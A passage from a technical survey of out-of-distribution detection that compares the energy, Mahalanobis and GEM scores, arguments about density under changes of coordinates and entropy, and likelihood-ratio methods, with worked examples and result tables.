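| ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| RegNet | 0.871 | 0.921 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.798 | 0.707 |
| Swin-T | 0.815 | 0.773 |

The energy score does better on the two convolutional networks, the type Liu and colleagues used, and worse on the two transformers, a newer design.

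## 2021: What the two scores compute when features are Gaussian

The objections to the energy score so far concern training, since cross-entropy does not fix the overall level of the logits. Now suppose training has gone perfectly, so that the features of each class are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix S, and the last layer has exactly the weights and offsets that Bayes' rule gives for such classes. Morteza and Li pointed out that even then, neither the energy score nor the Mahalanobis score ranks inputs by the density of their features. They proposed a third score that does rank inputs this way.

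### The energy score grows where the density falls

For Gaussian classes, the logarithm of P(k) p(z | k) is the linear logit f_k(z) minus ½ zᵀS⁻¹z, plus a constant. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it comes out of the sum over classes:

log p(z) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(z)) − ½ zᵀS⁻¹z + constant

The log-sum-exp is the energy score, which gives

−E(z) = log p(z) + ½ zᵀS⁻¹z + constant

The energy score is therefore the log density plus a term that grows with the squared distance from the origin, measured in units of S.

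Morteza and Li illustrate their argument with a single feature and two equally common classes, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The logits are 2z − 2.7 and −2z − 2.7, and the scores at four points are:

| z | Energy score | Log density | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.3 | −3.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17.3 | −33.6 | 64 |

As z moves from a class mean at 2 to 10, eight standard deviations away, the log density falls by 32 nats while the energy score rises by 16. The two logits average −2.7 at every z, and ordinary training also tends to produce a constant mean logit.

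When each threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution points, a detector that uses the density rejects points below about −3.6 or above about 3.6. A detector that uses the energy score rejects only points between about −0.43 and 0.43, so it accepts z = 10 and z = 1,000, and the two detectors never reject the same point.

With more features, the energy score differs from the log density in a second way. The logits are K weighted sums of the features, so a change in the features that does not change any of these sums does not change the energy score either. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in which the features can move without changing the score. Suppose we add a second feature to the example, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 8) keeps the energy score at 1.3 but lowers the log density by 32 nats.

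The energy score would rank inputs correctly if zᵀS⁻¹z were the same for all of them. This would require all feature vectors to lie on one ellipsoid centered at the origin, but Gaussian feature vectors don't.

Leaving out the quadratic term is harmless for some purposes. In *The Geometry Is the Memory*, Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026) fit Gaussian classes with a shared covariance to decide which of several learned tasks an image belongs to. They drop the term because it is the same for every task and cannot affect the choice. They distinguish this from scoring novelty, which compares different images, and note that a correction can change the ranking of the images even if it preserves the ranking of tasks for each image.

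*ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a different condition for the energy score to follow the log density. It treats exp(f_k) as the unnormalized density of class k and concludes that the integral of exp(f_k) must be the same for every class. In the Gaussian case with linear logits, each of these integrals is infinite, so exp(f_k) cannot be normalized into a density.

### The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class

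The Mahalanobis score keeps the quadratic term, and in the example it falls steeply from z = 2 to z = 10, as it should. It differs from the log density in a smaller way, because it uses only the nearest class instead of summing the contributions of all classes.

In the table, z = 0 and z = 4 both have a squared distance of 4 from the nearest mean, so their Mahalanobis scores are equal. But z = 0 is equally close to the other mean, so both classes contribute equally to the density there, making it twice as high as at z = 4. The Mahalanobis score also ranks z = 3.9, where the squared distance is 3.61, above z = 0, although the density at z = 0 is about 1.6 times as high.

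With K equally common classes, the log density is, up to a constant,

log Σ_k exp(−½ d_k²) = −½ min_k d_k² + gap

The nearest class contributes the largest of the sum's K terms, so the gap is between 0 and log K, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The gap reaches log K only at a point equally far from every class mean.

The gap is also minus the logarithm of the largest class probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) uses the same identity for ordinary logits. The gap is 0.01 when the Gaussian model assigns one class a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 when it assigns two classes a probability of 0.5 each.

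The order of two inputs can thus change only if their classifications differ in confidence and their distances are nearly equal. Suppose the largest probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5. The Mahalanobis score ranks the pair wrongly only if the confidently classified input has the smaller squared distance, by less than 1.4. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian class, the squared distance to the mean has an average of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, so a difference this small rarely matters. With 1,000 classes, the difference in squared distance could be as large as 13.8, but only if one input were equally far from all 1,000 means.

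The bound of log K depends on equal class shares. If one class makes up half of the data and another a thousandth, points at the same distance from the two means get the same Mahalanobis score, but their densities differ by a factor of 500, or 6.2 nats in log density, even when no other class is near.

Some papers overlook the gap. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) states as a theorem that the distance to the nearest class is a monotone function of the log density under Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. The proof shows only that the log density stays within a band of width log K around minus half the squared distance, and the points z = 0 and z = 3.9 show that the relation is not monotone. This probably matters little in practice, for the reasons above.

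Measurements on trained networks also suggest a small gap. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that an input is much closer to one class mean than to the others, and that the distances to the other means are useful for OOD detection. The density barely depends on those other distances. If the second-nearest class has a squared distance 20 greater than the nearest, its term in the sum is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

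### The GEM score

Morteza and Li correct both scores at once. Their Gaussian mixture based Energy Measurement (GEM) replaces the logits in the energy formula with the quadratic terms of the Gaussian densities:

GEM(z) = log Σ_k exp(−½ d_k²)

This is the log density up to a constant if the classes are equally common. If they aren't, the paper multiplies each term by its class's share. The quadratic terms give exactly the same class probabilities as the linear logits, so the classifier does not change. For a network, the paper estimates the means and S as Lee and colleagues did.

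They prove that a threshold on GEM makes the same decisions as an "ideal classifier" for OOD detection, which accepts inputs with density of at least λ. The matching threshold for GEM is log(Kβλ), where β = √((2π)^m det S) is the normalizing constant of each Gaussian and m is the number of features. The proof takes one line because the ideal classifier is defined as a threshold on the density.

This result establishes only the first of the four steps from a score to a verdict, the step from the score to a model's density. The second step is an assumption, since the result holds for real features only if they follow the fitted mixture. In a small example from Peng and colleagues with two Gaussian components, GEM matches the true density closely, but the match becomes noticeably worse when they replace one component with a gamma distribution, which is skewed.

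For neural networks, Morteza and Li define the ideal classifier by the density of the features, so they don't need the third step, from features to inputs. Their definition of "ideal" already includes the fourth step, from low density to OOD.

### What the theorems bound

Morteza and Li do address the fourth step for one kind of OOD data. Their main theorem assumes that the in-distribution features follow an equal mixture of K Gaussians with shared covariance S, and that the OOD features follow a single Gaussian with mean μ_out and *the same* covariance. It concerns the average of the exponentiated score

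G(z) = Σ_k exp(−½ d_k²)

which is proportional to the density. Let α_k be half the Mahalanobis distance between μ_k and μ_out. The theorem has two parts:

- The average of G over OOD features is at most Σ_k [P(an OOD feature vector lies further than α_k from μ_out) + exp(−½ α_k²)].
- The average of G over in-distribution features exceeds the average over OOD features by at most Σ_k α_k.

The first part follows from the triangle inequality. An OOD point within α_k of μ_out is at least α_k from μ_k, so class k contributes at most exp(−½ α_k²) to G there. At any other point, class k contributes at most 1. As the OOD mean moves away from all the class means, the bound goes to zero. The second part follows because two Gaussians with nearby means are hard to tell apart, so no score with a limited range can have very different averages over them.

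Morteza and Li conclude that detection improves with distance and fails as the distance approaches zero. The conclusion is reasonable, but both parts rest on upper bounds on the difference between the averages, which don't guarantee a minimum difference or bound FPR95 or AUROC.

The bounds are also very loose in high dimensions. Suppose there are ten classes with 512-dimensional features, and the OOD mean is at distance 10 from every class mean, so that each α_k is 5. OOD features typically lie about √512 ≈ 22.6 from their own mean, and practically none lie within 5. The first bound is then slightly above 10, but G can never exceed 10 with ten classes. The second bound is 50. The actual average of G over in-distribution features is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷. The first bound becomes informative only when the distance between the means exceeds about 45.

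A further result gives the difference between the averages exactly when the class means are at distance r from μ_out, in perpendicular directions, and S is the identity matrix. Working out the Gaussian integrals in it leads to

2^(−m/2) · [1 − e^(−r²/4) − (K − 1)(e^(−r²/4) − e^(−r²/2))]

The bracket shrinks as K grows, and Morteza and Li infer that more classes make detection harder. But at r = 10, going from ten classes to 100 lowers the difference between the averages by only about one part in a billion, so this change cannot explain any noticeable increase in difficulty.

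### The simulations and the role of dimension

Morteza and Li argue informally that as the number of features grows, OOD points centred on the origin lie further from it on average, and a detector may mistake them for in-distribution points.

They then simulated this arrangement, with the OOD features centred on the origin and 20,000 in-distribution points. FPR95 fell as r increased. With r fixed at 10, it rose when they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,000, and also when they increased the number of classes from 10 to 100 with 512 features.

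A calculation with normal approximations explains these trends. For ten classes and r = 10, half the squared distance to the nearest mean is on average about 35 nats larger for OOD points than for in-distribution points, whatever the number of features. But its standard deviation among in-distribution points is √(m/2), which grows from 7 with 100 features to 22 with 1,000. FPR95 for GEM is therefore below 1% with 100 features, about 32% with 512 and about 55% with 1,000. More classes also raise FPR95, because an OOD point is more likely to lie near one of the means. With 100 classes and 512 features, it is about 55%.

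Most of this error comes from using the density. When both distributions are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the score with the lowest FPR95 is the likelihood ratio, the in-distribution density divided by the OOD density. The OOD density in the simulation is a Gaussian centred on the origin with covariance S, and its logarithm is −½ zᵀS⁻¹z plus a constant. The log of the ratio is therefore

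log p(z) + ½ zᵀS⁻¹z + constant

In this simulation, the energy score with linear logits is the best possible detector even though it departs from the density. It does better than GEM, which follows the density exactly.

The difference is large. With ten classes and r = 10, the energy score, without constants, is about 100 ± 10 for in-distribution points and 15 ± 6 for OOD points, so FPR95 is nearly zero for any number of features. Only the ten directions of the class means carry information about whether a point is OOD. The energy score uses only these, while GEM also adds random variation from the other 502 directions.

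A different choice of OOD data reverses the result. Suppose the OOD features have the same covariance but are centred 30 units from one class mean, in a direction that does not affect any logit. The energy score then has the same distribution for OOD and in-distribution points, so its AUROC is 0.5. GEM separates them almost perfectly, because the average squared distance rises from 512 to 1,412. The better score therefore depends on where the OOD features lie, even when the Gaussian assumption holds exactly.

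### Results on real networks

Morteza and Li tested GEM on a WideResNet with the six OOD collections that Liu and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-10, GEM's average FPR95 of 37.21% was close to the Mahalanobis score's and slightly worse than the energy score's. For CIFAR-100 the FPR95 values were:

| OOD data | Energy | Mahalanobis | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 79.41% | 39.66% | 39.77% |
| SVHN | 85.82% | 43.93% | 43.87% |
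| Places365 | 80.56% | 90.12% | 90.43% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.32% | 98.47% | 98.31% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.47% | 33.35% | 33.13% |
| iSUN | 81.04% | 36.52% | 36.68% |
| Average | 73.60% | 57.01% | 57.03% |

Morteza and Li emphasize that GEM beats the energy score by 16.57 percentage points on CIFAR-100, but the Mahalanobis score beats it by practically the same margin. GEM's correction of the Mahalanobis score is valid in theory but makes almost no difference in practice, changing FPR95 by at most 0.82 points across both training sets and all six collections. Morteza and Li attribute the similarity to the bound of log K.

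Peng and colleagues report much larger differences. For a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, they list an FPR95 on Textures of 92.38% for the Mahalanobis score and 43.49% for GEM. If both scores used the same features and fitted Gaussians, almost half of the texture images would have to lie within log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of the Mahalanobis threshold. The two methods more likely ran with different settings, since Peng and colleagues used the configurations that earlier papers recommended for each.

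In the CIFAR-100 table, GEM does worst on the cropped LSUN images. It accepts 98.31% of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, and its AUROC is 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the energy score. GEM follows the fitted Gaussian density exactly, so that density must be high at these images. Either the Gaussians describe the features badly there, or the features of scene photographs fall where those of CIFAR-100 images are dense. The theorems rule out only the first explanation, because they assume that the features are Gaussian.

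## 2019 to 2022: Whether an exact density would detect unfamiliar inputs

If the features of the cropped LSUN scenes lie where CIFAR-100 features are dense, a better density model would not help GEM reject them. Suppose a researcher had the exact density of the training inputs. Steps 1 to 3 would no longer matter, and detection would depend only on step 4, the inference from low density to OOD. Several papers examined this case and found that even an exact density does not guarantee detection without some assumption about where OOD inputs lie.

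### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the fact that any object has many equally complete descriptions. A picture can be a grid of colour values or an encrypted version of that grid. If an invertible function f turns one description into the other, no information disappears, and a house number is still a house number. But the density changes:

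p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. As in a normalizing flow, its determinant measures how much f expands volume near x.

The simplest case needs only one continuous variable X with a positive density p. Let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, known as the cumulative distribution function, and take U = F(X) as the new coordinate. For any u between 0 and 1,

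P(U ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

so U has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The general formula agrees: the derivative of F is p, and p(x)/p(x) = 1.

For a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the density at 5 is 90 times the density at 8. If each value is replaced by its cumulative probability, these points become 0.5 and 0.9987, and the density is 1 at both. A threshold on the exact density would then accept every input or reject every input. A typicality test also fails, because every input's log density equals the average.

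Ordinary changes of coordinates also have large effects. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with the switch from Cartesian coordinates to a radius and angles. In the earlier Gaussian example, which has 3,072 dimensions, familiar points have variance 1 and unfamiliar points have variance 0.8. Under the exact density in Cartesian coordinates, the unfamiliar points have an average log density 307 nats higher than the familiar points, and the AUROC is practically zero. When the same points are described by a radius and 3,071 angles, the density is still exact, but the unfamiliar points' average is 35 nats lower and the AUROC is about 0.74.

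Pixel values can also be expressed in different units. Image files usually store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity, and a program can easily convert the values back. If one uniformly bright image has four times the light intensity of another, the conversion raises the darker image's log density, relative to the brighter one's, by 0.545 × log 4 ≈ 0.76 nats per colour value. The total is about 2,300 nats, which is roughly equal to the 3,300 bits by which Glow's log density was higher for the average house number than for the average photograph.

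### Coordinates that produce any ranking

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's result for an object should not depend on which invertible description of the object it receives. Density thresholds violate this principle, but classification satisfies it, since a perfect classifier for pictures can also classify encrypted pictures by decrypting them first.

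The mapping to a uniform density also exists in many dimensions, provided that the density is positive throughout a convex region. It passes each coordinate through its cumulative distribution function given the coordinates before it. A more general result lets someone choose the new density at every point. Let s(x) be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Keep the first D − 1 coordinates and replace the last one with

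∫ p(x_1, ..., x_(D−1), t) / s(x_1, ..., x_(D−1), t) dt, taken from 0 to x_D

The derivative with respect to x_D is p(x)/s(x). Since the other coordinates do not change, this is also the Jacobian determinant, and the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). The function s need not integrate to one over the old region, because the new region has a different size. For example, if s is 0.1 everywhere on a line, the transformed data spread over a length of 10.

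Someone could choose a group of ordinary inputs that makes up less than half of the data, then set s to 0.1 for that group and 1 elsewhere, with a smooth transition. That group would then be the anomalies under the exact density.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region there is an invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the data uniform. It then rotates a small area around the midpoint of the two points, by a half-turn near the centre and less towards the edge, which exchanges the two points without changing any volumes. Finally, it undoes the first step. So even if a normalizing flow's vectors are exactly Gaussian, that alone does not determine which images end up near the Gaussian's centre.

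Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with single pixels. Nearly all of their 15,625 pixels are shades of black, with each of three colour values anywhere from 0 to 10. About one pixel in a thousand is white, with values between 255 and 256, and one in ten thousand is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. The black range has a volume of 1,000, while the white and grey ranges each have a volume of 1, so the density is about 0.001 for both black and white but 0.0001 for grey. A viewer sees white specks on black, but a density threshold flags only the grey pixels. Grey pixels are the rarest, but the threshold takes no account of how different white looks from black.

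### How far the argument reaches

These results show what a change of coordinates can do, but they do not establish that colour values are bad coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector, but point out that the usual coordinates are hardly neutral. Manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to a standard reference photograph, software alters images afterwards, and the makers of CIFAR-10 reduced its images to 32 by 32 pixels. Anyone who relies on density should therefore justify the choice of coordinates with prior knowledge, for example about how anomalies are distributed.

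The argument also assumes that the density is positive everywhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath believe that the true density of photographs is zero at every image of a house number. If so, it remains zero after any smooth invertible change of coordinates, and an exact density detects house numbers whichever coordinates are used. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the photographs, however slight, makes the density positive everywhere. That is true, but the density at a house number could then be so small that only an extreme change of coordinates would raise it above the density at a photograph.

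The argument about coordinates is also limited for discrete data, because relabelling a finite set of possible images does not change the probability of any of them. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number colour values and still assigns higher probability to images of house numbers than to photographs, so coordinates in the strict sense cannot fully explain the problem. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories can be similarly arbitrary, such as how a language model splits text into units.

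### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

An identity in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) covers both densities and probabilities. Let P be the model's distribution, with density p, and let Q be the distribution of the data it scores, with density q. Write log p(x) as log q(x) − log [q(x)/p(x)] and average over Q:

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

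The divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is the average of log [q(x)/p(x)] over Q. It is zero if the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The entropy H(Q) is large when the data vary a lot.

If P is exactly the training distribution, its average log density on its own data is −H(P). OOD data therefore have a higher average log density whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q ‖ P)

In the Gaussian example, the unfamiliar points have 343 nats less entropy and a divergence of 36 nats, which gives the difference of 307. The divergence helps the detector, but the lower entropy outweighs it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound for single inputs. If the average gap between the two log densities is μ and their variances sum to σ², then a random OOD input has a higher density than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example the bound is 97%, and the true probability is far closer to 100%.

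The identity also helps to interpret the Glow results. Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per colour value for house numbers, so their entropy can hardly be higher than that. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits for the same images. The divergence of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least about 0.332 bits per value, or 1,020 bits per image, which is a substantial mismatch. But the CIFAR-10 model uses 3.464 bits per value for photographs. If 2.057 and 3.464 are close to the true entropies, photographs have about 1.407 bits more entropy per value than house numbers. Subtracting the divergence leaves the observed gap of 1.075 bits between the CIFAR-10 model's averages for photographs and house numbers. Nobody knows the true entropies, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left experiments for later because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

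The dependence on coordinates also comes from the entropy, because an invertible change of coordinates adds the average of log |det J(x)| to the entropy but leaves the divergence unchanged. When the coordinates are a radius and angles, the two Gaussians in the example have nearly equal entropies, so the average gap is almost exactly the divergence.

Like the coordinate argument, the identity fails to explain the reversal if P is exact and the two collections do not overlap. The divergence would then be infinite, and the average log density of OOD data would be minus infinity. Nobody observes this, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that errors in the models may be part of the problem.

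### Raising the entropy with noise

If low entropy gives OOD images their high likelihood, adding noise should lower that likelihood. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) first added Gaussian noise only to the house numbers and scored them with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This fits the identity. Because a divergence is never negative, the average log-likelihood of familiar images exceeds that of the noisy ones by at least the noisy images' entropy minus both H(P) and the model's own error. Adding noise raises this lower bound by increasing the noisy images' entropy.

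In practice, a detector has no labels showing which images to disturb. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), estimates how much to disturb each image using a separate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It compares the features of each test image with stored features of the training images and takes the highest cosine similarity, λ. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the test image and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. Images unlike the training data get more noise, which lowers their likelihood.

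Kim and Yoon also tested a version that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, as well as λ alone without any flow. The AUROC values with ResFlow, another normalizing flow, were:

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | λ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
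| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The results support the claim that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but they do not show that density is a good detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the noise-only version, λ sets the strength of the noise, and the flow does little more than measure that strength. Across all ten pairs of datasets, SPEM never beat λ alone by more than 0.0003.

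Kim and Yoon do not claim that it does better, but they argue that the flow can contribute when the similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers that separate the groups only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, SPEM then reached an AUROC of 0.816, but the flow's plain likelihood, without added noise, reached 0.997 on the same pair.

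### The best test between two distributions

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gave the best detector in Morteza and Li's simulation, applies whenever the density p of familiar inputs and the density q of OOD inputs are both known. By the lemma, among all tests that accept the same share of familiar inputs, a threshold on p(x)/q(x) accepts the fewest OOD inputs.

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs with p(x)/q(x) ≥ t, which the ratio test accepts, and let B be the set that some other test accepts. Suppose A and B have the same probability under p. Then the part of A outside B has the same probability under p as the part of B outside A. But q(x) is at most p(x)/t in A and greater than p(x)/t outside it. The part of A outside B therefore has no more probability under q than the part of B outside A, so the ratio test accepts no more OOD inputs than the other test. Since this holds at every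 threshold, the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

Zhang and Wischik give a one-dimensional example in which familiar points follow a standard Gaussian and OOD points follow a much narrower one with the same mean. If the narrower Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact density p has an AUROC of 0.06 and the ratio has an AUROC of 0.94. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar points, the density test accepts practically every OOD point. The ratio test rejects only points within 0.063 of the mean, so it still accepts 53% of OOD points. No test can do better, because the distributions overlap.

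With Bishop's constant q, the ratio is proportional to p(x), so thresholding the density is optimal. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that the density then has the best possible AUROC. Its derivation also gives a weaker sufficient condition, that the ratio is an increasing function of p(x). An OOD Gaussian that has the same centre as the familiar one but is wider meets this condition. If the OOD Gaussian is narrower instead, the density ranks inputs in exactly the reverse of the best order.

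Such cases require p and q to match in a particular way. Density is the right score for every possible training distribution only if q is constant. If q varies, it is higher at some point b than at another point a. Suppose q is twice as high at b, and the training density p is 1.5 times as high there. Density then ranks b above a, although the ratio p/q is a third higher at a.

A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same determinant, so the ratio p/q is unchanged. But a q that is constant in one set of coordinates is generally not constant in another. Anyone who thresholds a density therefore assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly in the coordinates in use, whether these are colour values, light intensities or a network's features.

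Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the OOD data uniform. The mapping that Le Lan and Dinh use does this whenever q, the density of the OOD data, is positive throughout a convex region. In one dimension, it passes x through the cumulative distribution function of the OOD data, whose derivative is q(x). OOD data then have density 1, and familiar data have density p(x)/q(x), which is the likelihood ratio. Finding such coordinates requires knowing q, so choosing coordinates and choosing a second distribution amount to the same assumption.

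### Four false beliefs

Zhang and Wischik use their example to argue that the high likelihood of house numbers was never a paradox. They say it seemed like one because machine-learning researchers believed four things:

- Density should be lower for OOD data.
- The reversal comes from something mysterious in deep learning.
- Density is suitable for comparing two distributions.
- Low density indicates a lack of samples.

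Their example refutes the first and third. It shows that the reversal can occur without deep learning, but not that the same explanation holds for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For that, they rely on Nalisnick and colleagues' observation that SVHN's house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10's photographs.

A low-density region yields fewer samples than a high-density region of equal volume. But a lack of samples need not mean low density, as the typicality argument showed.

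Zhang and Wischik still consider density "entirely reasonable" for finding outliers, which are unusual points of a single distribution. They regard OOD detection as a different task because data from another distribution may contain no outliers. This distinction explains why density can fail at OOD detection, but Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies to outliers too. A change of coordinates can turn an ordinary point into one with low density, so whether a point counts as an outlier by its density depends on the coordinates used.

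### Ratios to a background model

In practice q is unknown, so a ratio needs a substitute for it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made one from the training data. They assumed that an input combines a background, such as the empty space around a piece of clothing, with meaningful content, and that the two are independent. They trained one PixelCNN++ model on the original images and another on copies in which they had replaced randomly chosen colour values, typically 10 to 20% of them. The changes damage the content but leave much of the background statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels in

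log p(x) − log p_background(x)

They also tested the method on bacterial DNA in pieces of 250 letters, using a different kind of sequence model. The familiar bacteria belonged to ten classes discovered before 2011, and the OOD bacteria to 60 classes discovered after 2016. The AUROC values were:

| Familiar data | OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
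| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 |
| Older bacterial classes | Newer bacterial classes | 0.626 | 0.732 |

Penalizing large weights in the background model raised the likelihood ratio's AUROC to 0.994 on the digits and 0.755 on the DNA. On the clothing and digits, the likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels. On the DNA, it depended heavily on how many letters were G or C, and the ratio removed most of this dependence. Ren and colleagues also ran the Mahalanobis score for comparison, and it had an AUROC of 0.942 on the digits but only 0.525 on the DNA. The later relative Mahalanobis score applies a similar correction to features.

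Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use their identity to explain the improvement. When we average the log ratio over OOD data, the H(Q) terms from the two models cancel, leaving the divergence from the background model minus the divergence from the main model.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not explain the results by itself, because the ratio compares original photographs with altered ones, not with house numbers. Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish original from altered images. A perfect classifier's log-odds equal the log ratio of the two densities, up to a constant, so it should detect digits as well as the exact ratio does. The trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.455. Digits are unlike both sets of training images, so detection evidently depends a great deal on how each kind of network extrapolates to them.

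### Choosing the second distribution

Zhang and Wischik show that many detectors amount to ratios with different substitutes for q, which they call OOD proxies. These proxies include a model of general web images, a file-compression program, and a model that processes only small patches of an image. They also interpret a classifier's uncertainty as such a ratio, by defining a proxy that makes the two match.

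That last step is possible for any score. The energy score is the log of a likelihood ratio if the OOD density is proportional to p(x) exp(E(x)). This identifies the OOD data for which the score would be optimal, but it does not justify the score. In Morteza and Li's Gaussian case, such data follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin.

A language model that has learned from a huge range of texts is a natural proxy for unfamiliar text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a general model with a version of it that they had trained further on the familiar texts. These are AUROC values for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

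| Familiar text | OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | Short review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its range | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
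| Legitimate text messages (SMS) | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The value of 0.008 is due to text length. The probability of a text is a product of one factor per word, so shorter texts tend to have higher likelihood, and the review sentences are much shorter than the newsgroup posts. The ratio compares two models on the same text, which removes most of the effect of length. The pair is also easy for the earlier detectors in the same comparison, which all had an AUROC of at least 0.978.

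On the text messages, the ratio does worse than plain likelihood, and its score falls to 0.810 with the 13-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to get past filters. The general model is a good proxy for OOD text only if that text is natural language. Suppose a legitimate message has a log-likelihood of −60 under the further-trained model and −64 under the general one, while a misspelled spam message has −150 and −155. The spam's likelihood is 90 nats lower under the further-trained model, but its log ratio is 5, compared with 4 for the legitimate message, so the ratio ranks the spam as slightly more familiar.

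Proxies for images can also fail badly. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.851. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087 with MNIST as training data and FashionMNIST as OOD data.

The settings also usually depend on some information about the OOD data. Ren and colleagues used other OOD collections, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 photographs, to choose how many colour values to replace, although they report that artificial OOD data can serve the same purpose. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained the second language model on actual spam. The AUROC on text messages then rose to 1.000, but the method was now a classifier for a kind of OOD input that it had been trained on.

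## 2020 to 2026: Tests of the Gaussian assumption in trained networks

The Mahalanobis score depends on a fitted Gaussian model, which Lee and colleagues supported mainly by showing that the nearest class mean usually gives the right label. From 2020, researchers examined the features directly and found that the score often works for reasons its derivation does not cover, and that it can fail badly on networks that classify very well.

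### A Gaussian without classes

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) doubted that all classes share a covariance matrix. The last layer takes inner products of the features with its weight vectors, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction. In a network with only two features, trained on handwritten digits, the ellipses of the shared covariance fitted these elongated classes poorly, but the Mahalanobis score still worked well on larger networks.

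To find out why, they discarded the class labels. They fitted one Gaussian to all the training features and scored each input by its distance from the overall mean. They also divided the features into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over these components, so it can be computed for some of them alone. For the last layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC values were:

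| Components used | One Gaussian per class | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.9392 | 0.9392 |
| 10 to 512 | 0.9405 | 0.9394 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.8809 | – |

The first nine components explain about 70% of the variance. Using only these nine, a simple classifier labelled 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, its accuracy was 20.5%. Those 503 components are therefore almost useless for identifying the class, but they detect house numbers as well as the full set does.

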